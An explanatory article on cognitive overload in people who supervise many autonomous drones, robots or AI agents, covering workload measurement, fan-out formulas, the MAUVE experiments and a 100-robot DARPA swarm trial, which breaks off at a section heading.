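# Cognitive overload in people who monitor many autonomous agents, and what ethical decisions add to it

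## What does it mean to monitor many agents, and what is cognitive overload?

Cognitive overload occurs when a task demands more mental capacity than a person has, so that the person misses things, acts late or judges carelessly. People who supervise several robots, drones or AI programs at once are particularly at risk, because more than one may need attention at the same time.

Suppose one person in a control room watches eight delivery drones on a map. Two drones send requests for help within a few seconds of each other, one because it has lost its satellite position and the other because there is a car on its landing spot. While the operator reads the first request, a third drone descends towards a pavement where a crowd has gathered for a street party. No alarm sounds, because the drone's sensors report nothing wrong and it is doing what its software prescribes. The operator could stop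 it with one click but isn't watching it.

Each drone is an *agent*, meaning a robot, vehicle or AI program that pursues a task for some time without step-by-step instruction. A program that books travel or rewrites code on its own is also an agent. The eight drones form a *multi-agent system*, which is a group of agents that work in the same setting and whose actions can affect one another. For example, a drone that hovers while waiting for the car to move may force another to fly around it. The person at the map is the *operator*, whatever their job title.

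Engineers call the operator's work *supervisory control*: a person sets goals, leaves the moment-to-moment control to a machine and steps in when something goes wrong. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan breaks supervision down into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. An operator with a single drone can mostly do these jobs one after another, but with eight drones the jobs overlap, and an operator who is diagnosing one drone's lost satellite signal has stopped monitoring the other seven. The number of agents one person can supervise effectively, which researchers call *fan-out*, depends heavily on how often this happens.

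### Approving, watching, reviewing and setting limits

The effect of an operator's distraction depends on what the machine does when the operator does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles on this basis. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate, as when a drone waits in the air until the operator approves its landing. A person is *on the loop* if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override what it does. They compare this role to a switch.

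The two arrangements can look almost the same on a screen. One drone shows "Land here? Approve" and another shows "Landing in ten seconds. Cancel?" A widely used scale of automation levels puts approval and a limited time to veto on neighbouring steps, which suggests that the second only gives the machine slightly more authority. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role is different in kind, and the difference is large for an overloaded operator. If the operator neglects a gate, which requires approval, the parcels arrive late, unless the operator starts approving requests without reading them (*approval fatigue*). With a neglected switch, which only allows a veto, every landing goes ahead, including the one beside the crowd.

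Still, having a person approve each decision is often impractical. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), approval in aircraft and spacecraft control suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Having a person watch and intervene when needed suits work in which they may be too slow to decide every step.

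An operator can also review the agents' actions afterwards, from logs or in a weekly audit, and change how the agents behave next time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a three-month study of a system reviewed periodically in this way. Review in the strict sense comes too late to change the decision being reviewed. A clerk who checks a day's worth of automated letters before any of them goes out can still stop each one, so Baum and Laux count this as real-time supervision with a lag.

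Finally, people can set limits in advance, such as no landing within thirty metres of a group of people or no payment above a fixed sum. Nobody then needs to notice the third drone, provided that someone foresaw crowds and the drone can detect them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that real-time supervision may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need such guardrails before deployment.

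These labels apply to decisions rather than people. The same operator may approve landings at new addresses and watch routine flights with a stop button within reach, and may also have written the no-fly rules last month.

There is disagreement about whether someone who approves every action is *overseeing* anything. Baum and Laux argue that oversight proper belongs on the loop, and that a person who routinely clicks "approve" provides none. They are right about routine clicking, but an approver who reads each request and refuses the bad ones does reduce risk. Baum and Laux also allow one person to be both approver and overseer, though they think combining the roles strains independent judgement. A legal talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight* lists approval, monitoring, stop buttons and later examination as forms of human involvement that can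 serve the aims of oversight. On any of these accounts, putting a person in the right position is not enough. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer must understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. Overload weakens that understanding, even when the overseer can still stop the agents.

### Attention, workload and the two ways of getting it wrong

*Attention* is the selection of some information for processing at the expense of the rest. *Working memory* holds a small amount of information for some seconds while a person uses it, such as which drone was low on battery or which request is half answered. Both are limited. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways psychologists have explained the limit on attention. Early theories described a single channel, so a second task has to wait or is neglected. Daniel Kahneman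 proposed in 1973 that attention is one limited supply that a person can divide among tasks. Christopher Wickens argued that there are several partly separate supplies, with different ones for seeing and hearing, and for words and spatial layout. For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and watching the road both require the eyes.

Which theory is right makes a practical difference to the drone operator. If there is a single supply of attention, only the total demand matters. If Wickens is right, an operator who is watching a map will find two written requests harder to handle than one written and one spoken, even when each request takes the same time.

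*Workload* is the demand that a task makes on this limited capacity, but definitions vary. Babaei and colleagues note that a survey by Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, found 68 of them. Some place workload in the task, some in the person's effort and some in the resulting performance. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses two terms to avoid this confusion, *mental stress* for everything that acts on a person from outside and *mental strain* for its immediate effect on that person. A novice and a veteran who each monitor eight drones are under the same stress, but their strain probably differs.

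One of Wickens's definitions has the merit of being simple enough to calculate with:

workload = time required ÷ time available

Suppose each request for help takes 40 seconds to resolve, and both drones need an answer within a minute. The operator has 80 seconds of work and 60 seconds to do it in, a ratio of about 1.3. Any ratio above 1 is overload, and some of the work will be late, skipped or rushed. The ratio is a useful first check, but it weights every second of work equally, however hard the work is, and it leaves out any work that nobody listed, such as looking at the third drone.

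*Underload* is the opposite condition, in which a task demands so little that attention drifts. Performance is usually drawn against workload as an upside-down U, highest at a moderate workload and lower on either side. A person supervising agents can experience both underload and overload within a minute. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) describes long stretches of passive watching broken by sudden demands for fast and possibly safety-critical action. Averaging the workload over a shift would hide both extremes.

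The curve is only a rough guide. People under pressure try harder or lower their standards, and may keep up their results for a while, though at some strain to themselves. Babaei and colleagues also point out that performance can affect how demanding a task seems, because a person who has just failed at a task tends to rate it as more demanding.

A simulation by the US Air Force Institute of Technology estimated how often a pilot would be overloaded when controlling several aircraft. In *Modeling Pilot Workload for Multi-Aircraft Control of an Unmanned Aircraft System*, Colombi (2011) first simulated twelve hours of a type of single-aircraft mission that already left pilots close to capacity, and set a saturation threshold that the workload exceeded about 10% of the time. The model then gave one pilot several aircraft on quiet missions, with one short demanding event. The pilot was over the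 threshold 5.9% of the time with two aircraft and 29.3% with four, about five times as often. No real pilot flew these missions, and the percentages depend on where Colombi set the threshold. The model also left out the effort of monitoring and of keeping track of the situation, so the true load may well be higher. Colombi says this effort is hard to model because the aircraft's systems do not impose it directly.

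### How researchers measure workload

Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, how they perform or how their bodies react.

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate a task on six scales after finishing it: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original procedure weights the six ratings by how relevant the person finds each one, though many researchers now just average them. Either way, the final score runs from 0 to 100. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 articles that used a computer test modelled on a pilot's tasks. Easy versions of the test had an average score of 25.3, and hard versions 62.8. The questionnaire's main weakness for studying people who monitor agents is that they rate the whole task at once, after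 it ends. If a task has twenty dull minutes and one frantic one, the score doesn't show how much the frantic minute contributed.

A *second task* can track workload from moment to moment. People are given a trivial extra job, and the worse they do it, the less capacity the main job is leaving them. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, had 46 people keep a fleet of three, five or seven simulated drones fuelled during two one-hour sessions. The drones drifted about the screen without labels and crashed if they ran out of fuel. Every three to five seconds a small motor on the shoulder buzzed, and the participant had to press a foot pedal. With larger fleets, people pressed later and missed more buzzes. They improved on the second day, but practice did not remove the effect of fleet size. Workload also changed within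 seconds in response to events in the task, which is too fast to measure with a questionnaire.

The drawback is that the second task adds to the workload. Laboratory participants will put up with a buzzer on the shoulder, but an operator with real aircraft in the air has good reason to refuse it.

Bodily signals such as heart activity, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity may avoid this problem, because people need no instructions to produce them. But these signals are noisy. Pupils, for example, widen under mental effort and also when the room gets darker. Boehm and colleagues cite a driving study that compared all three approaches on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows roughly how much of the variation in a measure is due to the change in load. The questionnaire scored 0.95, the second task 0.76 and the brain signal 0.33.

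Workload measures also disagree more than they should if they all tracked the same thing. Babaei and colleagues take this as a sign that workload may not be a single quantity. A finding that a design "reduces workload" therefore means little unless we know which measure went down.

### Situation awareness

An operator can have time to spare and still not know what is going on. *Situation awareness* is the name for knowing, and the usual account, which comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels:

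1. Perception: the operator sees that the third drone is descending and that there are people below.
2. Comprehension: the operator grasps that the people are standing where the drone means to land.
3. Projection: the operator anticipates that in fifteen seconds the drone will be among them.

Each level depends on the one before. If the map does not show people, even a skilled and attentive operator cannot get past the first level, so the remedy is a better display. A failure at the second or third level is harder for an observer to detect, because the operator may have looked straight at the drone.

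Having more aircraft to monitor makes all this harder, because an operator needs a picture of the whole fleet and, from time to time, a close view of one aircraft. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich note that constantly switching between the two can damage awareness. Long passive monitoring can also damage it, even when little is happening. Operators may also fall into *automation bias*, accepting a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves, because it is easy to assume that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds.

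### Decisions that can wrong someone

Some of an operator's decisions are purely technical, such as which of two empty landing spots to use. An *ethically relevant decision* is one that can wrong or seriously harm someone, or that trades one person's interests against another's. Specialists now consider finding such decisions part of the job. Langer and colleagues, for example, expect overseers to detect malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory decisions.

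A drone operator might have to choose whether to land a drone with a failing battery on a road with traffic or in a schoolyard that is probably empty. In a hospital, a nurse may supervise software that ranks incoming patients by urgency. Moving one patient up moves another down, and the patient moved down may be the one who does not complain. In an office, an AI agent told to shorten a list of job applicants may drop everyone with a two-year gap in employment, and so remove many people who took time off to care for children.

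These ethical questions may arrive without being labelled as ethical. The drone may send "alternative landing site, confirm?", the hospital screen may show a changed order of names, and the office agent may report that it has finished the shortlist. These messages read like routine business, so an operator who is sorting messages by urgency has little reason to stop at any of them. Recognising the ethical question takes a demanding kind of situation awareness, because the operator has to understand who stands to lose, and that information may not be in the message.

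Sometimes no single message reveals the problem. Gaube and colleagues point out that checking whether a system treats groups fairly means looking across many decisions, over days or weeks. Each rejected applicant may have been turned down for a defensible reason, and only the whole list shows that most of them are mothers. Even a conscientious operator who approves the rejections one at a time never sees that list. This is one reason why putting a person at a screen is not enough for *meaningful human control*, which requires that a system respond to human moral reasons and that its actions trace back to a responsible person.

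## How many agents can one person supervise?

Whether one operator can supervise eight delivery drones depends first on how long a drone can operate without help and how long it occupies the operator when it needs help. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers combined these two times in a simple formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. Much of the later research deals with factors the formula leaves out.

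### The basic formula

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long an agent can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up, which includes working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the command. An agent goes through these two periods in turn, so a full cycle lasts NT + IT, and in each cycle the agent takes up IT of the operator's time. The number of agents that would exactly fill the operator's time is therefore

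FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

The 1 at the end is the agent the operator is handling. NT ÷ IT is the number of others that can carry on alone in the meantime.

Suppose a drone flies for 270 seconds without help and then needs the operator for 30 seconds. Each drone takes up a tenth of the operator's time, and fan-out is 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10. Engineers could raise it by making the drones more independent or their requests quicker to handle. Fan-out would be 20 if each drone could fly alone for 570 seconds, or 19 if a better screen halved the interaction time.

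The operator could reach ten, though, only if each request arrived just as the last was finished and the operator noticed every problem immediately. Real requests bunch together, and some problems come without a request.

### Adding the time that agents spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extended the formula to cover both difficulties. People can switch quickly between complex problems but solve only one at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one of them has to queue. A drone may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that it needs help, like the drone descending towards the street party. Cummings and Mitchell add these delays together as *wait time* (WT):

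FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds per cycle, fan-out falls from 10 to 4 (270 ÷ (30 + 60) + 1 = 4).

This drop is surprisingly large, given that a waiting drone takes up none of the operator's time. It happens because the formula counts the time a drone spends waiting for help as well as the time it spends getting it. A cycle now lasts 360 seconds, and the drone is waiting for help or getting it for 90 of them, a quarter of the time. In a fleet of four, an average of one drone is in that state at any moment. The same was true of the ten drones in the first calculation, each of which needed help for a tenth of the time. Fan-out on this definition is the fleet size at which an average of one agent is performing below standard. An operator might still cope with six drones, but more of them would be hovering, off course or worse.

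The extended formula is circular because it uses wait time to estimate the right fleet size, but wait time itself depends on fleet size. Waits measured with four drones probably underestimate the waits in a fleet of ten and overestimate those in a fleet of two, so a designer cannot confidently derive the right fleet size from waits measured at only one fleet size.

An operator who turns from one drone to another also needs time to recall where the new one is and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this delay as part of interaction time, because their software could record which drone an operator had selected but not when the operator had understood its situation.

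### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell took their wait times from the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE), a simulation in which one operator supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had to change the plans when targets or threats changed, make sure each drone attacked within a set time window and, in most versions, give the commands to arm and fire. A simulated commander occasionally sent the operator questions.

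Twelve people took part. Nine were serving officers or members of an officer training programme, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones on real missions. After at least an hour and a half of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, a quieter one with seven events that called for replanning and a busier one with thirteen. Each worked with one of four kinds of decision support:

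- *Manual*: a table of targets, deadlines and expected arrival times.
- *Passive*: the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone.
- *Active*: the timeline, plus software that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule.
- *Superactive*: the timeline, plus software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

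With the superactive version, the operator was on the loop when it came to weapons and handled only the exceptions.

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, estimated fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision support. The drop was 36% even with the superactive version, which relieved operators of arming and firing, because they still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

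The active version, which the designers intended to prevent overload, did badly. Its users kept trying to remove the busy periods that the software predicted and neglected problems that had already arisen. Accepting a recommendation could also create a new clash later in the schedule. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) explain that operators tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones when they only needed to sort out the next few minutes. According to Cummings and Mitchell, by the end the operators were not controlling the four drones effectively.

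The superactive version did best on several measures, but Mitchell and colleagues found that its users let the drones destroy more friendly targets by mistake. Cummings and Mitchell report signs of automation bias in this group in another paper on the experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Fan-out doesn't account for such errors because it is calculated entirely from times, so a drone that fires promptly at the wrong target looks like a success. A high fan-out is therefore poor evidence that an arrangement is acceptable when the operator's decisions can kill someone.

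The 36% and 67% figures are rough and should not be treated as fixed properties of the software. Only three people used each kind of decision support, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. The busier session clearly increased how long problems went unnoticed, but the overall difference between the four versions on this measure was not statistically significant.

I would also put less weight on the division between kinds of waiting than on the total.

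Cummings and Mitchell inferred that an operator had not noticed a problem if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. They would therefore have counted operators as unaware even if they had seen the problem and were thinking about it but had not yet clicked on the drone.

### Where the 70% rule comes from

In the basic formula, ten drones keep the operator busy every second. *Utilisation* is the share of working time the operator spends on tasks, and a common rule of thumb puts its safe maximum at 70%. Each drone in the example takes 10% of the operator's time, so the rule gives a limit of seven drones before accounting for waiting. Taking 70% of the lower figure of four would partly count the same delay twice, since one purpose of the spare time is to keep queues short.

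Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace the rule to a 1978 study of air traffic control by Schmidt. In Schmidt's mathematical model of queues, the average delay rose rapidly as the time controllers spent busy increased from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, and a 2010 study of people controlling several drones found a similar effect. The rule therefore has support from both a model and experiments, but all the tasks involved handling a stream of separate requests.

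Elementary queueing theory shows why trouble starts well before 100%. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait before the operator starts on one is

wait = IT × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With requests that take 30 seconds on average, this gives:

| Utilisation | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 80% | 120 seconds |
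| 90% | 270 seconds |

The wait grows at an increasing rate, with no sudden change at 70%. The right limit depends on how long an agent can safely wait. Waits in a small fleet are somewhat shorter than the table suggests, because a drone already in the queue cannot join it again. Waits are longer when requests vary widely in length, which matters if a few raise ethical questions that take minutes to settle.

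Lee and colleagues found no sign of a threshold in their own experiment either. In it, 28 people set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds between stretches of continuous work. The chance of an error rose roughly linearly with utilisation, from about 28% when people had been busy a third of the time to about 36% when they had been busy nine-tenths of the time. However, utilisation in this design rose with the time since the last break, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being busy from the effect of going without a rest.

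They found no sign that the effect built up from one stretch of work to the next. This matters when the 70% rule is applied to a whole shift, because the average can hide long stretches of unbroken work. An operator who works for fourteen minutes without pause and then rests for six has a utilisation of 70% over the twenty minutes, and so does one who spreads the same six minutes of rest over several short breaks. The first may have had a queue of drones waiting for most of the fourteen minutes.

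A larger experiment links utilisation to the waits in the fan-out formula. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, tested 74 people and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. With this relationship added, a computer simulation of the task reproduced the results more accurately and made better predictions for other teams of vehicles. Causation may run in both directions, since an operator who is slow to notice problems can build up a backlog. But if being busy does slow people down, each added agent brings its own requests and also lengthens the wait for every other agent.

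*Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment. Each person supervised five simulated vehicles for ten minutes, steering them around threats and searching their camera pictures for particular objects. The first group had five identical drones. The second had three of these drones and two slower underwater vehicles, which needed attention less often. The third had an even more varied team, including one drone that needed only a click when it arrived. The first group was the busiest and scored lower than the second. The second group was busy 64% of the time, and the third 54%.

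Nehme counted people as busy only while they were actively using the display, not while they were just watching it. Colombi's simulation also left out time spent watching. An operator at 70% utilisation on this measure can use the other 30% of the time to look for a drone that needs help but hasn't sent an alert.

### How well the formulas predict

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared the formulas with what people could do. Twelve people sent simulated robots into an unfamiliar maze to fetch objects. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a robot's camera pictures. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", along with any robots still inside. Each person worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots.

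The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but losses were clearly higher with six or eight robots than with two or four. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost, which made the best team size between four and six. Crandall and Cummings point out that the answer depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. If losing one robot had cancelled out ten objects, the best team would probably have been smaller. Likewise, in any fleet where a mistake can injure someone, the more weight the injury gets, the fewer agents one person should supervise.

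None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried gave this answer consistently. The basic formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger teams. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time was much longer in larger teams. With two robots, people had time to fuss over routes and often stepped in before a robot needed them. With eight, they left each robot alone until it arrived, and they also sent robots deeper into the maze. Neglect time thus depends partly on the operator's habits and the robots' tasks, as well as on the robots' capabilities.

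The formula with wait times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, which conflicts with Cummings and Mitchell's description of the formula as an upper limit. One likely reason is that the formula gives the team size at which one robot on average needs help, whereas the experiment was designed to find the team size with the best score. A team can score well even with two robots idle, so the formula is an upper limit only for operators who need to keep nearly all of their agents up to standard.

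### When agents depend on one another

The formulas also treat each agent as a separate job, but the eight delivery drones are not quite separate, since they can get in each other's way. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) classifies tasks by how the effort of commanding robots grows with their number, n, using the notation that computer scientists use for the running time of programs.

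An operator's effort can stay constant, written O(1), as the number of robots grows. For example, the operator draws a region on a map, and the robots divide it up and avoid each other. The command is the same for ten robots as for a hundred. In one field trial, a commander handled about a hundred robots, partly by giving orders to groups in this way.

The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, O(n), when each robot needs the same amount of separate attention. Kolling and colleagues give the examples of robots that search different areas independently and of an operator who must authorise each weapon release. Fan-out is a special case of this class. The weapons example shows that a task may stay in this class however well the robots coordinate, because somebody has decided that a person should judge each case.

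The operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, O(>n), when the robots have to work together but cannot coordinate by themselves. If the operator is steering several robots pushing one heavy box, correcting one may mean correcting the others too.

The difference can be large even for small fleets. Suppose again that each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, but that the operator must also spend 5 seconds on each pair of drones to keep their routes apart. Six drones form 15 pairs and take 255 of the 300 seconds available. Seven drones form 21 pairs and would take 315 seconds. In this invented example, the limit falls from ten drones to six, without allowing for waiting. Software that kept the routes apart would raise the limit back to ten.

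A system can move between these classes. Kolling and colleagues note that an operator who splits a swarm and gives each part separate orders may lose the advantage of constant effort. They also stress that command is only one part of the operator's work. One order may send a hundred drones across a city, but it doesn't help the operator see which of them are above a crowd.

Interaction between agents can even undermine the idea of neglect time, which depends on an agent getting worse when left alone. Sycara (2016) describes the opposite effect, *neglect benevolence*, in which a robot swarm may do better if the operator delays a command. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a swarm move into one formation and had to choose when to order it into another. The earliest moment was not always the best, and the best moment was hard to identify just by watching.

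In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) applies the same classification to AI programs to argue against having a person direct every program in a team, since the effort would grow at least in proportion to their number. Zhou proposes a coordinating agent that divides up the work, checks progress and reports conflicts to the user. In a travel plan, for example, the agent would report that the flight clashes with an evening show, so the user wouldn't have to follow each search. Zhou had not yet tested the system with users, so how much effort it saves is unknown. The user would also depend on the coordinating agent to identify the conflicts that matter.

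Agents that never interact can still fail together. If the whole city loses its satellite signal, all eight drones may need help at once. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the last one waits three and a half minutes. The operator's utilisation over the hour might still be low, and an estimate of fan-out based on average times would not show this delay.

### Why there is no universal number

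Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula to give an upper limit on how many similar, independent vehicles one person can control, rather than an exact prediction. Common complications, such as simultaneous failures or conflicting routes, lower that limit. In the earlier experiments they review, the number ranged from one to twelve for aircraft and from one to eight for ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles could do by themselves.

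More recent figures are just as specific to their tasks. *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (Moran, 2025) reports research led by Coventry University, which found that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles. Stewart Birrell, a professor there, described five as enough to keep the service efficient without overwhelming the operator. This figure helps in planning a remote control room for driverless buses, but it gives little guidance on how many armed drones or job-screening programs one person can supervise.

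Even within a single task, the number of agents one person can supervise depends on which part of the work is measured. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues gave fifteen active-duty drone pilots one, three or five simulated aircraft for 40 minutes at a time. The pilots had to keep a safe distance from other traffic while sending their aircraft to circle over a series of targets. After a warning of a possible conflict, they took 12 seconds on average to change course with one aircraft and 15 seconds with three or five. When two warnings came at once, they took about 30 seconds to respond to the one for the aircraft they were not looking at, twice as long as when it was the only warning.

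The pilots still kept their aircraft safely apart from other traffic, helped by a display that raised the alarm and showed which directions were clear, but their efficiency on the missions fell drastically as the number of aircraft grew. If safe separation is the only requirement, one pilot could supervise five aircraft and perhaps more, since Monk and colleagues tested no larger number, but five was already too many for a pilot to use well.

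## How could one commander handle a hundred robots?

In November 2021, one person at a time commanded swarms of around a hundred small robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In the experiments that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, the limit had been twelve or fewer. The swarms were taking part in the final field exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who belonged to one of the two teams that built swarms for the programme, answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

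The commanders gave orders to groups and left the driving to software. Much of their trouble began when they had to deal with vehicles one by one.

### What the commanders did

The swarm consisted of ground rovers and quadcopters, none costing more than about $4,000. In the main test shifts, the team fielded between 81 and 93 real vehicles and added 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way. The vehicles had to search the town for intelligence, find a "high-value target" and secure it. Printed square codes on walls and boxes represented what the robots were looking for, including hostile fighters, non-combatants and bombs. Some codes had a Bluetooth beacon that could disable a nearby robot until a "medic" revived it.

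The commander worked in a room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan before each shift, and the commander launched it in stages. The commander could also choose a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building, from a menu and point to the building. Software then picked suitable nearby vehicles, which planned their own routes and tried to get past blockages by themselves. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

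Only the commander directed the swarm, but other people changed batteries, watched for safety in the field and kept the communications running. One team member told the commander which plans and tactics to issue, so the commander did not always decide what the swarm should do.

### Measuring workload every five seconds

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heartbeat, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used the latest readings to estimate the load on the commander's thinking, hearing, speech and body. It combined these estimates with a figure for visual load into one score out of 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

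Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable scores. About 3% of them (377) were in the overload range, which adds up to roughly half an hour in 17 hours. None were in the underload range. Eight of the twelve shifts included some overload.

### When overload came

The amount of overload did not simply follow the number of vehicles, as five of the shifts show:

| Shift | Vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
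| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | up to 93 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November (visitors) | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 real and 50 simulated, under two commanders | 0% (one commander measured) |

The highest share came in a shift with only 26 simulated vehicles, which the team ran in a hotel conference room because of rain. The shifts also differed in commander, weather, tasks and missing data, so these figures don't rule out an effect of fleet size. The commander's activity at the time explains more than fleet size does.

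On 16 November a large group of distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift. The team wanted to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving, but many of them blocked one another. A commander would normally have waited for the vehicles to sort this out, but with visitors watching, this one started giving new orders early. In that period 70 of 432 scores, or 16%, were in overload, compared with just under 5% for the rest of the shift.

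The highest score of the exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes after the start, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck and whether those flying back had finished their task or been knocked out. The longest unbroken overload of that shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left, when the commander was again checking how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

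The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was struggling to issue orders to a few dozen simulated vehicles through a malfunctioning system.

The commanders' accounts fit this pattern. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles and every order meant picking them by hand. Both found manual selection a burden, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. Both also mentioned the effort of talking to teammates outside the virtual display. When the two commanders shared the largest swarm on 18 November, one found the work easier, but the other found it harder, partly because of the need to explain actions that might conflict with the first commander's.

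### How reliable is the 3% figure?

Adams and colleagues could not track the commanders' eyes because of the headset, so they estimated visual load using an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. One commander attributed 35% of the workload to vision, more than to anything else. The average also stays the same however crowded the display becomes, so the scores may have missed real peaks.

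Speech data were entirely or almost entirely missing for six of the twelve shifts, and the team filled these gaps from the model too. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift. Only five shifts yielded any good readings, which made up about 22% of the data from those shifts. The team replaced the bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Noise also fed into the estimate of mental load, so the malfunction affected that estimate as well as the score for hearing.

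Other errors probably pushed the scores up. Stress raises heart rate and breathing rate, and the software counted some of this increase as physical effort. Adams and colleagues think this happened on the visitors' day, when the commander was highly stressed but making little physical effort. Some of that day's measured overload may therefore have been stress. The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47. The commander with 70% of the overload scores did not recall ever being too overloaded to perform well, although people are not always good judges of their own performance.

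The trial had only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used the interface for several hours a week. The trial is good evidence that such experts can direct a large swarm and that their workload rises when the task gets harder, but we can infer little from it about how often a newly trained operator would be overloaded.

### Does success at the mission show good ethical judgement?

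The trial did not test ethical judgement. When a robot read a printed code correctly, the software looked up its meaning and showed the commander the matching icon. The commander never had to decide whether a person in a doorway was a fighter or a frightened resident, or whether someone was trying to surrender. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the connection was limited. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more recognition errors, or one that displayed confidence levels, might increase the commander's workload.

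The results also concern workload rather than how well the commander protected non-combatants, and a commander could complete the mission while treating some of them badly.

Real people were at risk in one situation, though. During a shift that combined real and simulated drones, the software was assigning both kinds to the same orders. The team told one commander to launch only simulated drones from the staging area. The commander later said a mistake would have been "potentially dangerous to the safety spotter crew". This was one of the two situations the commander remembered as overload. Because a mistake could hurt the crew, the commander had to check each drone and lost the main advantage of commanding groups.

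The 3% figure is also not a good estimate of the chance that an operator will be overloaded when an ethical decision comes up. The chance will be higher if such decisions tend to arise when plans fail or many things happen at once. In the period with visitors, about one in six scores indicated overload.

### Why the capacity models give lower numbers

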